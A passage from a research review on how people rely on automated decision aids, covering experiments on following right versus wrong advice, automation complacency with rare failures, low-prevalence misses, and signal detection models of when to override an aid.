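A hit is also a stricter measure than following right advice, because it required participants both to choose the recommended vehicle and to judge the information correctly. Someone who followed right advice but missed a harmless mistake in the information did not score a hit. The 65% aid may have produced more of these mistakes, which would lower the hit rate even if f_R stayed the same. Gegoff and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their analysis on the 90 missions that were identical in both conditions,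 and found the same or stronger effects. The figures still do not show whether people followed more right advice or just judged the information better.

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler task with many more trials. In their first experiment, 36 students judged whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. Each completed 400 trials alone, 400 with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and 400 with one that was right 50% of the time. Each aid had its own avatar, and participants received feedback after every trial. The better aid made about 72 wrong suggestions per participant and the worse one about 200.

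Participants using the 82% aid were significantly more accurate when its suggestion was right than when it was wrong, but the difference was not significant with the 50% aid. Participants were better at resisting wrong suggestions from the 50% aid, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as complacency towards the 82% aid. Since the task had only two answers, this means f_W was higher with the 82% aid. The paper's text does not report f_R separately for each aid.

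Two of the paper's analyses seem to conflict on which aid was better for accuracy. On difficult shapes, participants were about two percentage points more accurate with the 82% aid than with the 50% aid. But in the analysis that separated right suggestions from wrong ones, accuracy was higher with the 50% aid. That analysis weights right and wrong suggestions equally, so wrong suggestions count for half of the 82% aid's result, although they were only 18% of its suggestions in the session.

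Before these analyses, Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 participants because they were right on fewer than half of the difficult trials on which the 82% aid was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the four had not actively engaged in the task. But each of them had also followed more than half of the aid's wrong suggestions on those trials, which is the behaviour the experiment was meant to measure.

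The exclusion could have lowered the average considerably. If the other 32 participants followed 15% of such suggestions on average, including the four who were excluded, with rates between 50% and 100%, would raise the average to between 19% and 24%. The criterion did not apply to errors by the 50% aid, so it probably made the difference in f_W between the aids look smaller than it was.

In their second experiment, another 36 students did the same task, but trials with each aid and trials without one were mixed in random order. Participants were again less accurate when a suggestion was wrong, especially on difficult shapes, but this effect did not differ significantly between the two aids. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants struggled to form expectations about each aid, or concentrated on checking each suggestion. This analysis included all 36 participants, whereas the first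 experiment's analysis excluded some. Those exclusions probably reduced the difference between the aids, so they are unlikely to explain why only the first experiment found one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, tested three levels of AI accuracy on the same 54 participants. The participants predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI that was right on 60%, 75% or 90% of 20 cases, so it made eight, five or two errors. After each case, participants saw whether they and the AI had been right.

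Participants agreed with the AI most often when its accuracy was 90%. Wang and colleagues analysed the number of right and wrong recommendations that people accepted, rather than the rates. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations as accuracy rose, but they also received fewer, with eight at the lowest accuracy and two at the highest. The lower count therefore does not show that f_W, the fraction of wrong recommendations that people accepted, fell.

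The figures for right advice are more useful. People probably followed a larger share of right advice as the AI improved, because the number of right recommendations they rejected did not differ significantly between the three accuracies, while the number they received rose from 12 to 15 to 18. If participants rejected three at each accuracy, for example, f_R would be 75%, 80% and 83%.

Gegoff and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people managed a simulated swarm of vehicles with an aid that was 70% or 90% reliable. People were more likely to accept the more reliable aid's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and more likely to accept it without checking.

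The table sorts these results by what happened as the aid became more accurate.

| Experiment | Accuracy levels | Error trials per person | Following right advice | Following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated swarm | 70%, 90% | not given by Gegoff and colleagues | rose | rose |
| Zhang and colleagues, separate sessions | 50%, 82% | 200, 72 | no separate figure | rose |
| Zhang and colleagues, mixed trials | 50%, 82% | not given | no clear change | no clear change |
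| Gegoff and colleagues, basic display | 65%, 90% | at most 42, 12 | rose, measured by hits | no clear change |
| Gegoff and colleagues, detailed display | 65%, 90% | at most 42, 12 | no clear change, measured by hits | rose from 24% to 35% |
| Wang and colleagues | 60%, 75%, 90% | 8, 5, 2 | probably rose | unknown |
| Carragher and Hancock | 55%, 93% | 38, 6 | unknown | unknown |

None of these experiments clearly showed that people followed a smaller share of the aid's wrong advice when the aid was more accurate. The only changes the researchers found in f_W were increases. But finding no clear change is weak evidence when the more accurate aid made only a few errors, and the increase that Gegoff and colleagues found was barely significant.

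### Feedback and the length of the session

Participants must be able to learn an aid's accuracy before they can adjust to it. Feedback alone does not explain why the results differ, because Gegoff, Zhang, Wang and their colleagues all gave it on every trial, but what participants could do with it varied. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, each participant used one aid for 400 trials and could learn how often it was right. In their second, participants had to keep track of two aids at once, and the effect of accuracy on f_W disappeared.

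Session length may matter for the same reason. Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) gave people an aid that was right 60% or 90% of the time in a simulated maritime task. Participants used the aid too little at first and adjusted slowly to its performance. The 20 cases at each accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiment may have been too few for participants to adjust fully, especially because each person moved from one accuracy to another.

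### The difficulty of the task

People who are sure of the right answer have little reason to follow an aid, however accurate it is. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, participants' accuracy was 8 percentage points lower after wrong suggestions than after right ones on difficult shapes, but only 4 points lower on easy shapes. An aid's accuracy can therefore affect f_W less when the task is easy.

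Carragher and Hancock tested the effect of difficulty with two aids that were both right on 90.5% of pairs. One was wrong on the pairs people found easiest and the other on those they found hardest. The aids' mistakes lowered participants' accuracy on both kinds of pair, but more on the hard ones. Even on the easy pairs, which at least 89% of people judged correctly alone, some participants accepted the aid's mistake.

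Participants' overall accuracy rose by a similar amount with both aids, 7.6 and 6.6 points. The researchers had expected a larger gain with the aid whose errors were easy to spot. But only eight of the 84 labels were wrong, so making the errors easier to spot would barely change overall accuracy.

Difficulty cannot explain every difference between the results, because Gegoff and colleagues used the same missions for both displays, and Zhang and colleagues used the same shapes in both experiments.

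### Workload

Much of the early research gave people a second task, such as steering a simulated aircraft while watching for faults, so checking the aid took attention away from the other task. Wickens and Dixon found that people compensated for a poor aid in ways that protected their performance on the other task. Carragher and Hancock, as well as Gegoff, Zhang, Wang and their colleagues, gave participants only one task at a time, so people could check advice without taking attention away from another task.

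Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' study took 14.3 seconds on average to reach a correct decision with the 90% aid and 17.2 seconds with the 65% aid, which is some indication that they checked the better aid less. They did not report a different workload, however. The researchers did not track where people looked, and they note that they cannot tell whether participants ignored the details of the aid's reasoning or looked at them without understanding them.

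No experiment in the table compared low and high workload at each accuracy level. Workload may help explain why older and newer results differ, but the older experiments also used different tasks and aids.

### Whether people can check the advice

If people can't tell right advice from wrong, they can respond to an aid's accuracy only by following more or less of all its advice, so f_R and f_W must rise or fall together. If they can easily check each recommendation, they can accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones at any accuracy, and neither rate has to change.

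Manzey and colleagues (2014) varied the share of correct alarms from 10% to 90% in a simulated chemical plant, where participants also did other work. When participants could not check the alarms, most either followed nearly all the alarms or ignored nearly all of them. Following nearly all was more common when most alarms were correct, and participants ignored nearly all only when half or fewer were correct. When participants could check, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if checking took more effort. In a further experiment, a heavier workload led participants to ignore more alarms again.

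People's ability to check an aid's answers may also help explain why an inaccurate aid did harm in the lie-detection experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues but not in face matching. Without help, people did little better than guessing at lie detection but judged about three in four pairs of faces correctly, so they could recognise more of the face-matching aid's errors. The comparison is imperfect because the worst lie-detection aid was also much less accurate than the weak face-matching aid.

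The detailed display in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment made the aid's calculations easier to check, but f_W was higher with the 90% aid even so. Information like this helps people reject wrong advice only if they look at it, and they may look less often when an aid has usually been right.

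## What happens when aid errors are very rare

Most of the aids in the experiments above were wrong on at least 7% of trials. Some aids now in use fail far less often, so a person may work with one for a long time before it makes a mistake that matters. In the early 1990s, researchers studying cockpit automation asked whether people still notice failures after getting used to a system that mostly works.

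### Constant and alternating reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems and corrected malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participant had to notice it and respond.

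*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment with this design on 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The researchers defined reliability as the share of these that the routine caught, and set it in one of three ways. The last column of the table covers the first 100 minutes because the researchers switched the routine off for the final 20.

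| Condition | Reliability | Failures per block | Failures in 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 2 | 20 |
| Constant, low | 56.25% | 7 | 70 |
| Alternating | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 2 and 7 in turn | 45 |

Missing one of these failures is an omission error. A green "OK" light stayed on while the routine was failing, which amounts to wrong advice that nothing needs attention. The share of failures that participants missed is therefore the closest equivalent to f_W, the rate at which people follow wrong advice.

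The constant and alternating groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the alternating groups caught significantly more failures in every later block. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant groups' rate stayed low. When the routine stopped working altogether, the constant groups improved but did not catch up.

Reliability averaged about 72% across the high and low levels in both the constant and the alternating conditions, so the overall error rate does not explain the difference. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly encounter a device in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop revising it.

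This experiment does not show that people monitor highly reliable automation worst. Detection rates did not differ significantly between the constant group with two failures per block and the one with seven, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. This is only weak evidence that reliability makes no difference, because each of these groups had just six people, if the 24 participants were divided equally, and a participant in the high-reliability group could only detect 0%, 50% or 100% of the failures in any block.

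Other experiments did find an effect of reliability. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots with automation at low, moderate and high reliability, and found that they were more complacent when reliability was high and constant. In 1993, May and colleagues found that people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than people who monitored without automation.

The effect also depends on what else people have to do. In the 1993 experiments, participants whose only task was to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. Those with three tasks had reason to neglect the automated one. According to the 1992 report, the researchers told them to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also that the automated routine was not completely reliable and needed supervision.

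Participants may also have underestimated how often the routine failed. The pointer on the meter jumped back to the centre as soon as they caught a failure, but if they missed one, the computer corrected it after ten seconds. Someone looking elsewhere could miss both the failure and the correction, and so have no reason to start checking more often.

Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if reliability were between 99% and 100%. The highest reliability they tested was 87.5%, at which the routine still failed every five minutes on average.

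### One failure in a whole experiment

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used much rarer failures. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As the system's reliability increased, they trusted it more and monitored it less well, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. They also performed worse when the monitoring task was more demanding.

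The researchers also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to cover the same two studies and places this test in the second. With highly reliable systems, people's monitoring kept getting worse as they gained experience.

These results fit the view that people check a system less once they trust it. The results do not establish that trust was the cause, because reliability may have affected trust and monitoring separately. Tiredness or boredom could also explain part of the decline over the sessions. To separate these from the effect of a good record, a researcher would need to compare the decline with the decline among people who monitored a less reliable system for the same length of time.

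Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first failure of a decision aid. Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated industrial process. The aid gave correct advice for several trials, then failed without warning, giving wrong advice to one group and no advice to another. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

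Correct advice made participants faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Wrong advice and missing advice both made all three worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When the aid disappeared, participants mainly slowed down.

A likely reason is that people can see when advice is missing and know they must work out the answer themselves. Wrong advice looks the same as right advice until someone checks it. Experimenters who simulate a rare failure by switching the aid off will therefore tend to underestimate the harm of a rare wrong recommendation.

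### What a single failure can measure

If each participant encounters one aid failure, the researcher has only one catch or miss per person. That is enough to calculate what proportion of participants missed the failure, but not how often any one of them would miss such failures.

Suppose an aid makes only one wrong recommendation, and 20 of 40 people follow it. Each person may have had a 50% chance of following it, or half may always follow wrong advice while the other half never do. Both possibilities produce the same expected result, but they call for different remedies. Training or selecting individuals makes more sense if half of them never check the aid's advice.

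Giving each of 40 people two wrong recommendations could in principle show whether everyone is equally likely to follow one, or whether half always do and half never do. In the first case, with an independent 50% chance each time, about ten people would follow both, 20 would follow one and ten would follow neither. In the second, 20 would follow both and 20 neither. However, someone who notices the first failure may check more carefully afterwards, so their response to the second doesn't show what they would do if they had never seen the aid fail.

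Some people would have given the same wrong answer without the aid, so the proportion must also be compared with a baseline, such as the one Wickens and colleagues' control group provided.

The result may also depend on which case the aid gets wrong. If all 40 participants see the same wrong recommendation, the researcher measures only how they respond to that one, which may be unusually easy or hard to reject. Having the aid fail on different cases for different participants reduces this risk, but the estimate is still uncertain because there are few observations. With 40 people, the 95% interval around a proportion of 50% runs from about 35% to 65%.

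### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss rare events when they have no aid. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of bags, they miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Many decision aids help people find rare things, so a miss caused by this effect can look like overreliance on the aid.

The effect is large in face matching, where the target is usually a mismatch, meaning two photographs of different people. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed 25% of mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only 10% were.

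*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for images of white blood cells. The paper reanalyses data from students who had to identify "blast" cells, which were the cancerous ones in this task. When 10% of the images showed blast cells, students missed 51.1% of them on average. The students knew the proportion before each block and received no feedback during the main part of the experiment, so neither ignorance of the proportion nor feedback about it explains the misses.

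One explanation is that people lean towards the common answer before they have looked closely, because it is usually right. Another is that the same ambiguous cell looks more like a healthy one to them when cancerous cells are rare. Epping and colleagues attribute the effect to both kinds of bias, in how people respond to information and in how they evaluate it. For image search tasks, Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that people also give up sooner when targets are rare.

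These biases are systematic, so asking more people does not necessarily correct them. When Epping and colleagues took the majority answer of seven students, most kinds of error became less common. But at a blast cell prevalence of 10%, the average student missed more than half of the blast cells, and the majority answer missed even more.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Users received no feedback on two thirds of the images, and 20% of those images were blast cells. The other third were test images, and users saw the correct answer after each response. Blast cells made up 20% of the test images for some users and 50% for others.

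When blast cells made up 20% of the test images, individuals missed around 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the stream without feedback and wrongly flagged around 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. When blast cells made up 50% of the test images, individuals missed fewer of them in the stream and flagged more healthy cells, even though the stream had not changed.

Because a third of all images were test images, the change also raised the share of blast cells among all the images users saw from 20% to 30%. Either this higher share or the feedback could have made users more inclined to answer "blast".

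The researchers also asked some users for a probability instead of a yes or no. They used the test images to measure how much these probabilities were too low or too high and corrected them, first for each person and again for the average of nine people. In the condition with 20% blast cells in both streams, this reduced misses to around 9%, with only about 3% false alarms. So the averaged probabilities still contained much of the information needed to find the rare cells, even though many were on the wrong side of the cutoff between "yes" and "no".

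### Rare targets and rare aid errors

The frequency of the target and the frequency of the aid's errors are separate quantities. For example, a hypothetical passport-checking aid that misses 1% of mismatches and wrongly flags 1% of genuine matches is 99% accurate however many travellers are impostors. The table shows what it would do with 100,000 pairs of photographs.

| Mismatches among the pairs | Mismatches missed | Matches wrongly flagged | "Match" labels that are wrong | "Mismatch" labels that are wrong |
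|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 0.11% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 999 | 0.001% | 91% |

When one pair in a thousand is a mismatch, most of this aid's warnings will be false, but its "match" labels will almost never be wrong. An officer may learn to distrust the warnings and accept the "match" labels without looking, even though the aid is equally accurate for both kinds of pair. A single rate for how often the officer follows wrong advice would average these two very different habits.

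An aid can also be highly accurate just because the targets it should detect are rare. An aid that labels every pair a match is 50% accurate when half of the pairs are mismatches and 99.9% accurate when one in a thousand is, but it misses every mismatch in both cases.

Mueller and colleagues separated the two quantities in an experiment. They used 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 (10%) were mismatches, and a face-recognition system that classified every pair correctly. Participants judged each pair unaided, then judged it again after seeing the system's output. The researchers told them that around 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs.

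One group of 54 people saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 meant a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by a similar amount with the system's help, but nobody reached 100%, which they could have done by accepting every answer.

The system made no errors in this experiment, so f_W is undefined and participants could not overrely. When they still missed a mismatch after seeing the system's answer, they were rejecting correct advice. A researcher who saw the missed mismatches but not the system's labels might easily have blamed overreliance.

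Participants' trust in AI, which the researchers measured with ten questions in the second group, did not predict how much they improved, but their unaided accuracy did. Mueller and colleagues divided each person's improvement by the largest improvement possible. For an aid that is always right, this ratio is the adoption rate. People who were more accurate without the aid had higher adoption rates, with a correlation of 0.37. They may have been better at seeing why the system disagreed with them.

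The group that saw only labels leaned more towards answering "same" than the group that saw scores. In the label group's first answers, this tendency grew rapidly and then levelled off. Mueller and colleagues conclude that labels alone can bias people towards declaring a match, because nine in ten labels are "match" and the labels don't show how close a decision was.

A third group of 111 people, who judged the same pairs without any system, complicates this conclusion. Their tendency to answer "same" did not differ significantly from the label group's tendency in its first answers. The scores seem to have reduced a bias that people had anyway, and there is less evidence that the labels created one. The comparison is not exact, because the third group rated every pair for similarity before deciding whether it was a match.

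The table lists this experiment alongside others on face matching. Carragher and Hancock's experiments, described in the previous section, used equal numbers of matches and mismatches.

| Experiment | Share of mismatches | Aid's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Papesh and Goldinger | 10% or 50% | no aid |
| Carragher and Hancock, weak aid | 50% | 45% |
| Carragher and Hancock, strong aid | 50% | 7% |
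| Mueller and colleagues | 10% | 0% |

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of a passport check, where both mismatches and aid errors are rare. Mueller and colleagues mention an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which mismatches were rare, but its fictitious system had an unrealistically low accuracy, which may have discouraged people from relying on it.

Officers expect few impostors and few mistakes by the aid, so they are probably more likely to accept the aid's label when it wrongly calls an impostor a match. When it wrongly flags a genuine traveller, they have a reason to reject the label because impostors are rare. Experiments with equal numbers of matches and mismatches may therefore underestimate how often people accept false matches and overestimate how often they accept false mismatches.

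### From 70% accuracy to above 99%

Many leading face-recognition systems are more than 99.9% accurate in tests on standard sets of high-quality images. Most experiments on overreliance use aids that are right on 60% to 80% of trials. Whether the results of these experiments apply to such accurate systems depends partly on how f_W changes with accuracy, and the existing data do not show how it changes.

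With the detailed display in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, f_W was 24% at 65% reliability and 35% at 90%. If f_W rises in a straight line with reliability, it will be about 39% at 99.9%. If it instead rises by the same amount each time the error rate falls by a given factor, it will be about 75%, because the error rate falls 3.5-fold between 65% and 90% reliability but 100-fold between 90% and 99.9%. Both calculations fit the two measured points exactly, so we can't tell from them which is right, and the difference between those points was barely significant.

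The aids also differ in how many errors participants see. The table shows this number for a 100-trial session, assuming errors occur independently.

| Aid accuracy | Expected errors | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | practically zero |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Participants who use an aid that is 70% accurate see many errors and can learn what they look like. Most who use a 99.9% accurate aid see none, so they cannot tell from experience whether its accuracy is 99% or 99.9%. They depend on what the researchers tell them, which can affect how often they follow the aid both when it is right and when it is wrong. Kokje and colleagues found this when they labelled the same AI 70% or 95% accurate.

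A short run of correct advice before a failure does not fully reproduce long experience. An aid that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting five trials in a row right. Participants who see five correct recommendations may come to trust the aid, but they have much weaker evidence of its reliability than an officer who has seen it handle thousands of travellers correctly.

The errors are also likely to be of a different kind, because a weak aid makes mistakes on many ordinary cases, while an excellent one fails on a few unusual ones. Mueller and colleagues note that some errors of face-recognition systems are obvious to people. But people and systems also tend to find the same pairs similar, with a correlation of about 0.5 between their similarity ratings for matching pairs. A person's success at rejecting the errors of an aid that is 70% accurate is therefore weak evidence of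 how they would handle the few errors left at 99.9%.

People don't accept all advice even from a nearly perfect aid. Mueller and colleagues' participants overruled a system they knew was over 99.9% accurate, and Carragher and Hancock's participants scored well below an aid that was right on 97.6% of pairs. If people reject some right advice at these accuracies, they may also reject some wrong advice, so f_W need not approach 100% as errors become rare.

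The experiments by Bailey and Scerbo, Singh and colleagues, and May and colleagues suggest that people who monitor automation while doing other work miss at least as large a share of failures when failures are rarer. A miss rate measured at 70% reliability may therefore understate the rate for more reliable automation. The effect of rarer errors is less certain, even in its direction, for people who have only one task and see a recommendation on every case. In the 1993 experiments, reliability did not affect participants who only monitored. But Zhang and colleagues' students, who used two aids in separate sessions, followed more of the wrong suggestions from the better aid.

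## When following a mostly correct aid is a mistake

The students' readiness to follow the better aid's wrong suggestions may have been good judgement, although Zhang and colleagues took it as a sign of complacency. If an aid is right 95% of the time, most of its recommendations that seem slightly odd will still be right. Someone who follows all of these will usually be correct but will also accept many of the aid's errors.

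*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, states the usual view that the ideal rate of over-reliance is 0%, and adds that reaching it takes a well-calibrated AI and discerning users. People who can't reliably tell wrong advice from right can approach 0% only by also rejecting a lot of right advice. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much right advice they would reject, and whether following less wrong advice is worth that loss.

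### Suspicion and the threshold for overriding

Signal detection theory describes decisions made from noisy evidence. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, explains it with a memory test in which people say whether they have seen a face before. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes 50% of the new ones for old. The second person scores lower (74% against 84%) but is equally good at telling old faces from new. The scores differ because the second person answers "old" when a face feels less familiar than the first person would require.

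Advice works in a similar way. Each recommendation evokes some suspicion, which is higher on average when the recommendation is wrong. The simplest version of the theory assumes that suspicion follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for both right and wrong advice. The average is 0 for right advice and d′ ("d-prime") for wrong advice. This distance d′ is the person's sensitivity. At d′ = 0, the person can't tell wrong advice from right. At d′ = 1, the average wrong recommendation is more suspicious than 84% of right ones.

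The person overrides the aid when suspicion exceeds a threshold t. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, the follow rates are:

f_R = Φ(t), f_W = Φ(t − d′)

A higher threshold raises both follow rates without changing d′. Researchers can also calculate d′ from the follow rates, since d′ = z(f_R) − z(f_W), where z is the inverse of Φ.

### The best threshold

At a level of suspicion x, the curve for wrong advice is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as high as the curve for right advice. Multiplying this by (1 − a)/a, the odds that any recommendation is wrong, gives the odds that a recommendation with this much suspicion is wrong. In a two-option task where both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the person should override when these odds exceed 1. The best threshold is therefore:

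t = d′/2 + ln(a/(1 − a))/d′

*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* gives a general form of the same rule, in which the best threshold is where the two curves cross after each is multiplied by how often it applies and by how likely a right answer is to earn a reward.

The first term, d′/2, is the midpoint between the two averages. The second term raises the threshold if the aid is right more often than wrong, with the largest increase for people with low sensitivity. The table shows an ideal decision-maker with d′ = 1.

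| Aid accuracy | Best threshold | Right advice followed (f_R) | Wrong advice followed (f_W) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.91 | 82% | 46% | 70.5% |
| 0.80 | 1.89 | 97% | 81% | 81.4% |
| 0.95 | 3.44 | 99.97% | 99% | 95.01% |

This person follows 46% of the wrong advice from the first aid and 99% from the third, although their ability to spot errors is the same. If they kept the threshold of 0.91 with the third aid, they would follow only 46% of its wrong advice, but they would also reject 18% of its right advice. Their final accuracy would be 80%, compared with 95% if they accepted everything. A rise in f_W with the aid's accuracy, such as the one from 24% to 35% in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, is therefore not by itself evidence of poor judgement.

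People who are better at spotting errors should follow fewer of them, as the next table shows.

| Aid accuracy | Best f_W at d′ = 1 | Best f_W at d′ = 2 | Best f_W at d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 46% | 21% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 81% | 38% | 15% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 68% | 30% |
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | 90% | 51% |

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives a similar rule from a person's confidence in their own answer. A worker who wants to be as accurate as possible should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence is no higher than the AI's accuracy. If an employer penalises reliance on AI, the worker will keep some answers they should have given up. For example, if the AI is 90% accurate and the penalty is worth ten percentage points of accuracy, a worker who is 85% sure will keep their own answer, although the AI's is more likely to be right.

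Some aids also display their confidence in each answer. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) argues that siding with whoever is more confident, the person or the AI, is rational but does not always improve accuracy. Helping people judge their own confidence more accurately reduced errors when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but substantially increased them when it did not.

### Unequal costs

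Following wrong advice is sometimes much worse than overriding right advice. If it is r times as costly, the best threshold becomes:

t = d′/2 + [ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln r]/d′

The worse the consequences of following wrong advice, the lower the threshold should be. The table shows the effect for an aid with an accuracy of 0.95 and a person with d′ = 1.

| Cost of following wrong advice, relative to overriding right advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice overridden |
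|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 56% | 13% |
| 19 | 31% | 31% |
| 100 | 2% | 88% |

When accepting a wrong recommendation is 10 times as bad as overriding a correct one, the best threshold reduces the person's accuracy from 95% to 85% but also reduces their total loss. If overriding a correct recommendation counts as a loss of one unit, accepting every recommendation results in a loss of 50 units per 100 trials, compared with about 40 using this threshold.

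*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), by researchers who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, gives a version of this formula that includes the benefits of right decisions. It defines over-reliance as "a criterion too lenient for the stakes". By this definition, f_W alone can't show that someone over-relies, because the same f_W may be too high for some stakes and too low for others. The paper also points out that a test that rewards only catching errors will reward indiscriminate suspicion.

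Some evidence suggests that stakes affect how readily people override an aid. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. When right answers earned a reward, participants followed the AI less and rejected its answers more often. They may have lowered their thresholds, thought harder (which would raise d′), or both. When there was no reward, participants with the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. The threshold calculation can't justify following such an aid, although participants may not have known how often it was wrong.

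People may also adjust their thresholds less than they should. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* discusses several explanations for this in memory tests. One is that people estimate the strongest and weakest memories they will encounter and put the threshold somewhere in between. Someone who judged advice this way would not account for how often the aid is wrong.

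### High f_W with too little reliance

The calculation changes how to read some results from earlier sections. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants followed 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice about used cars, which gives a d′ of only about 0.3. At such a low sensitivity, the best policy with an AI that is right 75% of the time is to follow nearly all of its advice. Participants judged 64% of the cars correctly, but would have judged 75% correctly if they had accepted all of the advice. They therefore relied on the AI too little, even though they followed most of its wrong advice. The displays tested in the study changed how often participants followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

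Berger and colleagues applied signal detection theory to cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Here, a in the formula is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, which averaged about 62% across their ten datasets. The switch rates given earlier, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong, imply a d′ of about 0.4. With the best threshold for this sensitivity, participants would have switched to right advice 91% of the time and to wrong advice 82% of the time. They would have been right in about 63% of disagreements, compared with 52% in the data. These figures are averages, and more switching would have helped with the hotel reviews but not with the book reviews.

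Berger and colleagues also simulated a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and, if they disagree, a second unaided person decides. The second person rejected wrong AI answers 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the AI's advice directly, but agreed with right AI answers 71% of the time, compared with 34%. Overall accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher with the independent procedure, although it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A researcher who compared the two methods only by how often people rejected wrong AI answers would choose the less accurate one.

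### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in earlier research. People who use an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow it too little. Yet researchers who count these people's mistakes often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that they follow it too much.

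Guo and colleagues measure reliance by the switch fraction, which they call the reliance level. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely the person and the aid are each to be right given that information. The ideal decision-maker also follows some wrong advice, because they don't know the right answers.

Suppose a radiologist and an aid disagree about ten scans, and each scan has two possible answers. Five scans are clear, and the aid is right on 90% of such disagreements. The other five are blurred, and the aid is right on 40%. The ideal decision-maker follows the aid only on the clear scans and gets an average of 7.5 answers right. Following the aid on all ten scans gives an average of 6.5, and never following it gives 3.5.

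| Reader | Clear scans on which the reader follows the aid | Blurred scans on which the reader follows the aid | Expected right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reader A | 4 | 4 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Reader B | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

Reader A follows the aid on eight scans. The best possible result at that reliance level is 6.9, from following it on all five clear scans and three blurred ones. The difference between 7.5 and 6.9 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often or too rarely. The difference between 6.9 and 5.9 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong scans. Reader B has the ideal reliance level but chooses the scans poorly, and does worse than Reader A.

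Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the largest gain that combining the two sides could give over the better side alone. In this example, that gain is 7.5 − 6.5 = 1, so the figures in the table stay the same.

One of three experiments reanalysed in this way was by Bansal and colleagues, who had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to improve performance because they made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did rely on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on some questions when they should have followed it on others, so advising them to trust it less would probably have achieved little.

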